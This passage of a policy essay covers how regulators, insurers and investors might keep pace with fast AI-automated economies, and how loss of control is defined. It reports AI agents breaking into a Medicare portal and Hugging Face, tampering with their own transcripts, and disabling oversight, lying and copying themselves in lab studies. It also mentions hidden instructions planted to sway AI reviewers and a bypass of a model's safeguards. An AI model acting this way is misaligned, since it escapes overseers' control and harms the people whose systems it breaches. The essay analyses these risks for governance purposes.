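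That yield could reflect fear of a rogue model, a price war or an expensive data centre contract, and nobody can tell which. The price carries no information about the worst case. As thezvi points out, if AI killed everyone, the shares and the bonds would perform identically, so no investor can profit by pricing that risk correctly.

Prices also leave out harm to other people unless the company has to pay for it. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues for a second prospectus covering the risks to the public.

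Investors who noticed a problem at Anthropic would have trouble correcting it. One special share, held by a company that the founders control, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. This might protect the company's safety goals from impatient shareholders, but if the founders are wrong, public shareholders can't outvote them.

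Investors can still refuse to provide more money. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for most companies to go years without new investment. But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's spending commitments, nearly all for computing, had reached $895.4 billion by the end of September. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate, so it will need either very fast growth or more outside money.

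### Who would pay for checking

The best reason to doubt that the Hollow Economy will arrive is that owners, lenders and insurers all lose money when a firm makes expensive mistakes. Catalini and colleagues accept much of this argument. They expect verification to become one of a firm's most valuable assets, because customers will pay for guaranteed work when anyone can produce plausible work. They also expect better tools for summarising what agents do, simulated practice that trains experts faster, and AI systems that fall back on safe behaviour when supervision lapses.

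The Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s, because inspecting a boiler costs much less than paying for an explosion. An insurer of automated firms could likewise demand logs, tests and a working off switch before offering cover.

How much a firm spends on checking depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 million has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and $300,000 of checking a year would prevent it. The checking is worthwhile for society because it avoids an average loss of $1 million a year. But the owners can lose only their $10 million, so checking saves them just $100,000 a year on average, and they have no financial reason to pay for it. If the law required full insurance, the fair premium would be about $1 million a year without the checks and close to zero with them, so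 the owners would save about $700,000 a year by checking. This is the argument for requiring insurance, which Delaware's draft law leaves optional.

The solution works only if someone can insure the harm. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company also described the AI insurance market as young and said that cover for some liabilities might not be available. It is also unclear who would be liable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports the company's warning that customers might sue it even over agents they had set up and supervised themselves, and that legal doctrines based on human decisions remain unsettled.

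Fast growth would make insurance even harder to price. Insurers estimate risk from past claims, and a serious claim can take two years to settle. If a firm has doubled its output every year, three-quarters of everything it has made is less than two years old, so the claims record would cover only the oldest quarter, probably from factories and software that the firm has since replaced. By the time an annual policy came up for renewal, the business would also be twice as large as when the insurer priced it. Insurers could write monthly policies and demand live access to the firm's records, much as some motor insurers track how their customers drive, but they would need their own people or AI systems to interpret the data.

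## Why regulators fall behind, and how they could speed up

An insurer can refuse to cover an automated firm, but only a public authority can order it to stop. Before the order has any effect, someone has to notice a problem, understand it, work out who is responsible, have the legal power to act, use it, and make the firm comply. Officials sometimes take these steps out of order or several at once, but any one step can hold up the rest.

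### How long each step takes

The table gives a recent example of each step. Its last column shows how much an economy that doubled every year would grow in the same time.

| Step | Example | Time taken | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian Medicare portal, until OpenAI recorded it | Up to 54 days | 11% |
| Understanding | OpenAI's email about the portal, until Australian officials confirmed the flaw | 5 days | 1% |
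| Finding who is responsible | The start of the July attack on Hugging Face, until OpenAI traced it to its agents | 9 days | 2% |
| Legal power: passing a law | The EU's AI Act, from proposal to adoption | 3 years 2 months | To 9 times its size |
| Legal power: waiting for it to apply | The AI Act, from adoption to its last high-risk duties | 4 years 2 months | To 18 times its size |
| Acting | Release of Anthropic's Fable 5, until the US government had access suspended | 3 days | 1% |
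| Enforcing | The EU's competition case over Google's shopping search, from opening to fine | 6 years 7 months | To 95 times its size |

Steps that concern one event at one company are quick, but writing a law or proving a contested case against a firm takes longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but less than a month beforehand the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules. Long lead times are common for European product rules because manufacturers have to redesign their products and committees have to write technical standards. For example, the EU adopted its new Machinery Regulation in June 2023, and most of it applies from January 2027.

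The EU fined Google in 2017. Google appealed, and the EU's highest court did not settle the case until September 2024, almost 14 years after the investigation opened. Much of that time was spent hearing Google's side, and a faster regulator would have to shorten that process. Routine cases end much sooner, but an order to halt a fast-growing group of automated firms would probably be contested as strongly as Google's fine was.

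### Two incidents in 2026

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system whose owner the company could not yet name. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team had found the unusual activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already stopped it when the two companies' teams made contact. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, reports a gap of roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation.

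The Medicare case took longer. An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, early on 19 June Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs on 10 September, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff checked the claim after the weekend, confirmed it on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

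About 89 days passed between the break-in and the shutdown. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to tell the agency, which then took less than six days to respond. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". His government was also slow to open the email, but an instant response would have shortened the delay by only about a fifteenth.

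Laws that require companies to report incidents could shorten the 29-day delay. European data-protection law gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give the largest AI developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. A California law already gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. If OpenAI had followed a 72-hour rule from 12 August, Services Australia would have known 26 days sooner, or 14 days sooner under a 15-day rule. But both state laws cover only grave incidents, and the reports go to state officials, so neither law would probably have helped Australia.

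None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days, because they start only when the company finds out. Shortening that period takes better monitoring inside the company. OpenAI has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause work automatically if the problem remains unresolved, according to CyberScoop. That is a far better target than reviewing old runs weeks later, though it applies only to problems that the monitoring detects.

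### The governance-lag argument

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) argues that delay may be more dangerous than the changes regulators are trying to keep up with. Shaoshan Liu directs work on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines, at a research institute in Shenzhen. He says delay makes every other harm worse because job losses, accidents and concentrated market power set in before anyone deals with them. He doesn't claim that slow government always does more harm than lost jobs.

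Liu builds on an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to change while nobody knows what it will do, and once its effects are plain, too much depends on it. He then divides governance lag into three parts:

- Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see where machines are at work and what has changed as a result.
- Institutional lag runs from a confirmed signal to a substantive response, such as a new legal duty or a formal review. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't end it.
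- Distributive lag is the time until help, such as retraining or wage insurance, reaches the workers and regions that lose out.

His warehouse example shows how observational lag can arise even when the statistics are accurate. Mobile robots take over moving goods while the staff keep picking, packing and checking. Everyone still has the same job title, so employment figures don't change, even though the robots have taken part of each job and employers may soon offer fewer hours.

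How much an agency sees matters as well as how quickly it responds. If firms reported only one robot in ten, an agency could respond to every report within a week and still miss most of what was happening.

Responsibility is harder to trace, Liu argues, because each robot depends on several companies. Suppose warehouse robots begin dropping heavy pallets the morning after a software update. An inspector starts with the warehouse operator, which decided where the robots work. The operator blames the integrator that installed them, and the integrator blames the maker. The maker says the robots follow the control platform's commands. The platform's owner had switched overnight to a new version of another company's AI model. That model's developer may be in another country and may never have heard of the warehouse.

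Liu wants each company in the chain to answer for the decisions it controls, without making all of them liable for everything. That requires records linking the model version, the platform, the integrator's settings and the result on site. Software firms already keep a similar record, the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Liu would also have large users of robots report regularly on their sites, tasks and operating hours, with set thresholds that trigger a review. He finds that existing rules, including the AI Act, robot-safety standards and China's 2026 standards for humanoid robots, don't require such reports.

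Most of the systems Liu worries about are still in research, pilots or early commercial use, as he acknowledges, and data on them are thin. Physical robots also spread slowly because each site needs money, safety certificates and installation work. If that continues, regulators will have time to catch up, and his title will look overstated. But he worries that a software update could later improve all the installed machines at once. His proposals also focus on workers, so they have the same weakness as the Hawley-Warner bill when a factory has never employed anyone. The chain of records would be just as useful in such a factory.

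### A fast order, and the law behind it

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department acted within days, before the technical questions were settled. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

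Officials and the company examined the problem afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the danger.

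The order took effect quickly because Amazon noticed the problem, a single company controlled all access to the models, and that company obeyed. Commerce could also act by private letter, without a hearing or public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. A mistaken order to an AI company leaves its customers without service for some weeks, but officials would have more reason to hesitate before cutting power to a steelworks without warning, because metal could solidify in its furnaces.

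The letter's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

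Ramzanali and Lenhart would call the order "regulatory debt". Programmers build up technical debt when they take shortcuts to ship a product on time, because every new feature then takes longer to build on the untidy code. In this view, governments build up a similar debt when they stretch laws written for other purposes. American privacy law grew this way. In 1988 Congress protected video-rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee, but it never passed a general privacy law for companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with rules written for AI and the technology markets around it.

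Powers borrowed from an older law let the Commerce Department respond in days, whereas Europe's purpose-built law will take more than seven years to go from proposal to full effect. The problem comes with the next case, when officials have to work out whether the old law covers it and the company's lawyers say it doesn't. Ramzanali and Lenhart can't yet show how serious that problem is. Even so, a government could avoid most of it by passing an emergency power before it needs one. Anthropic objected to the order but supported giving the government a power to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process.

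Congress can also discourage delay. Kornbluh recommends deadlines with default rules that take effect if an agency misses them, as in American law on hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress scheduled bans on burying untreated waste, which would take effect unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards first. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency issued the last main batch in May 1990, the month of the final deadline. More funding would also help. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs.

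### Firms that move to looser rules

A government that speeds up its regulation may still lose firms to one that doesn't, as in Critch's version 1c and Binder's example of a ban in a single American state.

Fast growth would make this pressure much stronger, because a region with strict rules could quickly lose a share of output that few governments could ignore. At today's rates, strict rules might slow one of two equal-sized regions from 2% growth a year to 1%, and after four years it would still have 49% of their combined output. If the strict region's output instead doubled every two years and the other's doubled every year, the strict region's share would fall to 20% in the same time.

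Some of the history supports Critch and Binder. Around 1900, many of the largest American companies registered in New Jersey because its company law was permissive. When the state tightened that law in 1913, companies moved to Delaware, and they stayed there after New Jersey repealed most of the changes. Something similar happened with credit cards. In 1978 the US Supreme Court let national banks charge customers in any state the interest rates allowed in the bank's home state. South Dakota abolished its limit, Citibank moved its card business there, and other states loosened their own limits.

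Strict rules can spread from one state to others. California has had stricter exhaust rules than the rest of the country since the 1960s, and carmakers complied because the state had too many car buyers to give up. More than a dozen other states later adopted its standards. Strict rules don't easily drive factories away either. A 2017 review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules do make a country lose some trade, jobs and plants, mainly in energy-intensive industries, but that the effects are small compared with general trends in production.

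A company can change its registration with some paperwork, while a steelworks needs ore, power and a port. That explains much of the difference, and it suggests that automated factories would be less mobile than Binder fears. But firms rarely move old factories, so production shifts mainly through where they build new ones. In an economy that doubled every year, half of all factories would be less than a year old, so evidence from slow-growing industries probably understates how quickly production could shift.

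California's success also depended on its customers. Liu would use the same leverage by basing reporting duties on where robots are used, so that foreign suppliers have to comply to sell there. This should work for automated firms that make goods for households. It would work badly for factories that sell mostly to one another, since they could do without the strict region's shoppers. Governments would then have to control something those factories could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

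In the June suspension, one country's order switched off a product for users worldwide because the developer was within that country's reach. But the order didn't cover Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was one of the models Anthropic found could reproduce the suspect results.

### Faster reports, readers and inspectors

Suppose a regulator's six-month lag is made up of two months waiting for company reports, two months reading them, a month deciding and a month's notice to the firm. If firms reported continuously and AI read the reports, the first four months could shrink to a day or two. An economy that doubled every year would still grow by 12% in the remaining two months. Cutting the whole lag to the five days mentioned earlier would leave firms little chance to object.

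AI can already speed up the review of records. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face used language models to pick out suspicious signals, then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline of the attack. Hugging Face was examining its own records, though, and a regulator would first need the right to see a company's records.

Continuous reporting can take years to set up. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, partly because they had to piece together trading records from many sources. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single database of orders and trades. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, with each day's activity due by 8 a.m. the next day. The database was a big improvement, but an economy that doubled every year would have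 grown 256-fold between 2012 and 2020.

Identifiers could make it quicker to find who is responsible for an AI agent. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out which companies were exposed to it, and governments backed a worldwide system of 20-character codes for firms that trade in financial markets. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes similar identifiers for individual copies of an AI system, so that anyone dealing with one could look up information about it. If each agent had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face might have known whom to call on the first day. But an agent that steals a password can also leave off its identifier, so websites and banks would have to turn away agents without one.

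A label is useful only if someone responds when contacted. National Law Review suggests copying financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their automated systems. Each highly autonomous system would have a senior person with the authority to pause it and enough understanding to know when to do so.

Regulators could also put their own staff inside the firms. American regulators station inspectors at every nuclear power plant and examiners at the largest banks. An embedded examiner who sees an odd figure can ask about it the same afternoon, without waiting for a report. Kornbluh describes a plan, commissioned by California's governor, for state-licensed auditors to oversee the largest AI laboratories continuously.

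Supervisors who are close to a firm don't always act on what they know, however. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. They had known about many of the bank's weaknesses for months but had not forced it to fix them before customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

### Who checks the checking systems

A regulator that relied on AI would soon need people to investigate the AI's alarms. Suppose automated firms file a million reports a day and 100 of them reveal a serious problem. An AI that catches 95% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,100 alarms a day, of which 95 would be real. Fifty examiners who each investigated 20 alarms a day would get through about a tenth of them. Officials could add a second AI to sort the alarms, but somebody would have to check that one too.

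Firms might also write their reports to sway the AI that a regulator uses to read them. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling AI reviewers to give favourable assessments. An automated firm could hide similar instructions in its reports to a regulator. Its software might even learn to sway the regulator's AI without being told to, because some wordings led to fewer inspections.

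Officials could test an AI checking system without repeating all of its work by planting reports with known violations and counting how many it catches. Airports test their human screeners the same way. In 2015, according to leaked figures, undercover testers got mock explosives or weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

Another method is to regulate the checkers themselves. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002, under the SEC, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors, who could reopen a file and redo the work, found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The average audit is probably better, because the board concentrates on riskier ones. An inspector of AI supervisors would need the same access to the original records, and enough time to follow a few cases from start to finish without the AI's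 help.

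## When lost oversight becomes loss of control

Officials who have lost track of an automated industry may still be able to shut it down, so losing oversight is not the same as losing control. Published definitions differ on where one becomes the other.

### Four definitions and one awkward economy

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, comes closest to a shared definition. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This covers more cases than the 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control". For example, a government that knew how to shut down its automated factories would have a clear path, but it might be unable to get through a winter without them.

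Bengio and colleagues cover only active loss of control in their chapter, not passive loss, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control weakens. Active loss would require AI systems that can undermine control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed where they have the opportunity.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, according to Georgetown University's CSET. The code refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That phrase doesn't require the loss to be lasting, so read literally, it would include a coding agent that deletes a customer's database against instructions, as one did in 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the EU can't have meant to include such cases, because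 the code covers only risks big enough to affect the European market.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose three grades of event instead of a single line between control and loss of control. They grade each event by its severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt, and use economic damage as a stand-in for both. An event that causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage is a "Deviation", which they don't count as loss of control. That figure is an American threshold for a national-level cyberattack, adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control causes more damage than that, and people can contain it, though perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would. They searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but could estimate the economic damage in only 12, of which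 eight were Bounded and four were Strict.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines AI that improves AI. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper discusses "loss of oversight and control" under one heading, but in its argument oversight is lost first. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance and the expertise to spot faults, which makes it easier for misaligned systems to corrupt their successors or escape containment. The paper treats "erosion of checks on power", where one state or company becomes too strong for the others to restrain, as a separate risk.

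Suppose that machines run nearly all of a country's industry. No official, director or economist can explain why the machines build what they do, but the shops are stocked, the hospitals work, and a shutdown order would still take effect.

| Source | Where this economy would fall |
|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Outside their chapter, and close to passive loss |
| EU code of practice | Probably not loss of control, since people can still shut the models down |
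| Stix and colleagues | No grade, because there is no damage to measure |
| Chan and colleagues | Lost oversight, which makes loss of control more likely |

An AI-run economy that outgrew human oversight would not clearly count as loss of control under any of the four schemes. Apollo's fits worst because it uses money lost as a measure, which makes sense for a blackout but works poorly for an economy that is making everybody richer. Stix and colleagues deliberately leave out good outcomes, and also human disempowerment, which they consider too uncertain. They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", so people may be unable to say exactly when it happened.

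*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) counts gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence by small steps, as loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does too, and describes it as unintentional, with many AI systems involved and no single defining event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sets a much higher bar for permanent disempowerment. Dependence alone isn't enough. People must have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it.

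### Why people have influence now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines why the economy would keep serving people as it does today. It distinguishes two ways in which people keep large institutions working roughly in their interest. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is a side effect of being needed. A café owner doesn't have to care about her customers to serve them, because they have wages to spend, and they have wages because somebody needs their work. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so most production has had to please people who work.

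States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue, and half the workforce goes on strike. The government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If taxes on automated firms supplied 95% of the revenue and taxes on wages the rest, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. Even dictators have needed guards, who might refuse to shoot, and automated police and armies would remove that risk.

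Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as evidence, because their rulers tend to be less answerable to citizens who pay little tax. Binder makes the same comparison and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". He adds that the balance of power between countries would also change, since a small population with automated industry could field more weapons than a much larger one without it.

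The oil comparison is suggestive, but the evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and still is. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals had not made them more authoritarian in the long run, a finding that others dispute. Oil states are also a mild version of what Binder describes, because they still need people to staff their offices and armies. A well-governed oil state shows that good institutions can survive when a government doesn't need its people's taxes, but not that they would survive if it didn't need its people at all.

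Culture is the third institution in the argument, after the economy and the state. An ideology that ruined its followers used to weaken as they did, because only people could pass it on. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful ideology could spread without a healthy population to pass it on.

### How one loss leads to another

The economy, the state and culture are supposed to correct one another, as when a government breaks up a monopoly, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can let one of them weaken the checks on it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both law and public opinion, and automated firms would have far more money to do this.

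Attempts to fix the economic problem can also turn it into a political one. Suppose automation wipes out most wages, and the government taxes automated firms and pays every adult an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it. The government has lost a reason to listen to them, and it could threaten to cut off the payments if it disliked a protest.

People could lose control of an AI-run economy even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. They might not object until late. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first stages of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

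Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until some can't afford necessities. Christiano's savings calculation, described earlier, gives a reason to think that owners who reinvest could avoid relative disempowerment, but that reason doesn't extend to people who own very little to begin with.

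### Objections and replies

Voters might refuse to let this happen. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal entity called the "A-corp" for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that governments can redistribute money to people who lose their jobs, and that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. The political influence of pensioners supports this argument. Most no longer work and hardly any could serve in an army, yet politicians court them because they vote. However, pensioners live among taxpayers, police officers and soldiers whom the state does need, and who have parents and expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when the state doesn't need those people either, and no country has yet been in that position.

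The outcome also depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair, because if progress stalled while a tenth of important work still needed people, those workers could strike and would have a great deal of bargaining power. But a stall would not by itself restore what people had already given up. For example, a country that had closed its farms would still depend on the machines that replaced them.

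Perhaps machines that no longer needed people would leave them alone. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies that they need only want something people have, such as land or energy. Laws that let people and AI trade with each other would help while both sides gained, but the gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as the machines' need for them ends. In simplified form, the law protects people only while

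d + c > h

where d is how much the AI depends on people, c is what a conflict would cost it, and h is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI.

Suppose people need 4% of resources, and the AI would lose 3% without their help and another 2% in a conflict. Its total loss would be 5%, more than the 4% it could take from people, so it does better by obeying the law. If machines then learn the remaining human tasks, the AI would lose only the 2% from conflict, and the protection fails. But if the economy doubles twice while human needs stay the same, those needs fall to 1% of resources and the protection returns. A rich machine economy could therefore be safer for people than a poor one, provided that growth supplies what they need. Growth wouldn't supply more farmland, and the share of resources that machines lose in winning a conflict might also fall.

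A last objection is that control may not be worth so much. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI, as an airline passenger decides where to go without flying the plane. The comparison holds as long as she can choose another airline or complain to someone who can ground the plane.

### Four tests

The definitions bundle together several things that can come apart. Four questions separate them:

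- Can people see what is happening?
- Can they change it?
- What would stopping it cost them?
- Do the systems act against attempts to stop them?

Better reports can help people who lack oversight because they can't see what an AI-run economy is doing, but they won't help people who can see it and can't change it. This is the main reason to ask separately whether people can see what is happening and whether they can change it.

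Whether people can change a system is also a separate question from whether they can stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares societies entangled with AI to societies that can't switch off their power grids without immense harm. The comparison is apt, but few people would say that humanity has lost control of its power grids. Engineers know what the grid is doing, and regulators can change its rules, so they seldom need to stop it. People lose control of a system they depend on when they can't redirect it.

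The harm from shutting down an automated sector depends less on the sector's size than on how much other production remains. Suppose ordinary farms, power plants and factories in two countries once made 100 units of necessities a year, and each country now has an automated sector that makes 200. In the first country, most of the old producers survive and still make 80 units. In the second, competition has cut their output to 10. Both countries now produce more than twice what they once did. If they shut down their automated sectors, the first would have a hard year on its remaining 80 units, but the second would have only 10 and would face famine.

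People lose skills as well as buildings. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in abilities they think machines will soon replace, so stopping could become harder before automation arrives. If the second country needed 60 units to survive and could expand ordinary production by 30% a year, rebuilding would take about seven years. A workable threshold is that people can stop a system in practice if their stores and remaining producers would sustain them until they had replaced what it supplies.

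There is early evidence, at least from the laboratory, that AI systems can resist oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and parameters to new servers. Chan and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. In February 2026, before the July attack on Hugging Face, the safety report concluded that the systems of the time fell well short of what loss of control would require.

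Every test needs a named group of people, because a firm's owners may be able to stop something that its customers can't. The list leaves out harm because a system that nobody can influence may happen to behave well for years. It also leaves out permanence because nobody can observe it in advance, although the cost of stopping and the degree of resistance give some idea of how hard it would be to go back.

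The four tests matter even though they don't measure whether AI systems' goals match people's. Failing all four might be harmless if the goals matched, but people who can't see what the systems are doing can't check that. If people can't change the systems, they can't correct a small mistake in what the systems were built to do.

### Four cases

| Case | See it? | Change it? | Cost of stopping | Do the systems resist? | Time needed to go back |
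|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but audited | Yes | Yes | Low at first | No | Days or weeks |
| Opaque, with an off switch | No | Only crudely | Low | No | Days to stop, months to understand |
| Too costly to stop | Partly | Hardly | Extreme | Not necessarily | Years |
| A few owners in control | Owners only | Owners only | Low for owners, extreme for the public | Yes, on the owners' orders | Perhaps generations |

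In the first case, robot makers double their output every year. Examiners work at each site, the firms send their records to a regulator daily, and the regulator shuts one randomly chosen plant for a day each month to check that it can. This is not loss of control under any definition, but it could become so without anyone breaking a rule. After seven years the sector is 128 times larger, so the regulator needs far more examiners or has to trust AI to do most of the reading. Meanwhile, older producers close and stopping becomes more expensive. A good result on the four tests in one year is weak evidence of a good result three years later.

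The second case is a network of trading firms whose dealings nobody can explain. A government can disable the chips it runs on, and people have other suppliers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* supports the idea that controlling computing lets people keep some leverage over AI. The "or" in the EU's phrase "direct, modify, or shut down" is ambiguous. These firms are already out of control if losing any one of those abilities is enough, but not if people must lose all three.

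An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. Officials who can't tell a good year from a dangerous one will probably leave a profitable network running. They also won't notice if the firms begin to buy generators or rent chips abroad, which could stop the switch from working long before anyone tried it. The second case is therefore less stable than the first, even though both start with a working switch.

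The third case is version 1c of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where governments get detailed reports but could stop the companies only through civil war. The machines need not resist, because the people who depend on them would resist on their behalf. This is close to passive loss of control, and *Superintelligence Strategy* would count it as loss of control. Stix and colleagues could not grade it until the damage began.

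People might be able to end their dependence on the companies, but it would be slow. They would first have to rebuild other sources of food, power and medicine while the companies were still running, as in the seven-year example, so that they could stop the machines without starving. This would work only if the companies tolerated it, and in the story they eventually consume the farmland it would need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* would count the dependence as permanent disempowerment only once no such plan could ever work.

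In the fourth case, a dozen people own nearly all the automated firms, and only they understand the firms and can stop them. The owners have not lost control, but to the public the result may feel much like an economy run by AI for its own purposes. The machines would also resist any attempt to stop them if their owners told them to. Bengio and colleagues would not count this as loss of control, since somebody controls the systems. Chan and colleagues would classify it as an erosion of checks on power.

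The fourth case is worth keeping separate because its remedies differ. Better alignment would not help the public here, and could make things worse by making the machines more obedient to their owners. Competition law, taxes and elections might help if people used them early enough. Later on, the public could not win over the troops as earlier populations could, because an automated garrison would not change sides. In February 1917 much of the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds it had orders to suppress, and the tsar fell within days.

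Human owners differ from machines in some helpful ways, since they quarrel and die, and some can be shamed or persuaded. But they may lose control too. If rivalry among the dozen pushes each to let software decide faster, as happens with Critch's directors, their economy could become the third case, and the owners would be among the people who can't stop it.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

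Two people who answer all four questions the same way but disagree about whether to say "loss of control" are disagreeing about words. Bengio and colleagues leave passive loss aside in their chapter, while Barrett and colleagues include gradual loss, and much of that difference is about words. So is most of the argument over whether rule by a few owners counts as loss of control and whether a loss must be permanent.

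Such disputes still have practical effects when the words appear in law. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 requires AI developers to report serious incidents, including loss of control. A developer who reads the term narrowly will report fewer incidents. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for facts, such as whether an agent ignored a stop command and how long it took to shut the agent down.

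The main factual disagreement is about what institutions do when they no longer need people. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to drift away from human interests, while *How to Count AIs* relies on voters to prevent that drift. Oil states and pensioners offer some support for each view, but neither is a close analogy. How likely future AI systems are to resist control is also an open factual question. Bengio and colleagues report that experts range from thinking catastrophic outcomes implausible to thinking extinction possible, largely because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and how people will use it.

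The harm from shutting down the AI systems that run an economy is easier to study now than the systems' motives. For example, researchers can find out how many months a country's grain stores would last and how many people still know how to run a water treatment plant by hand.

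## Warning signs that could be measured

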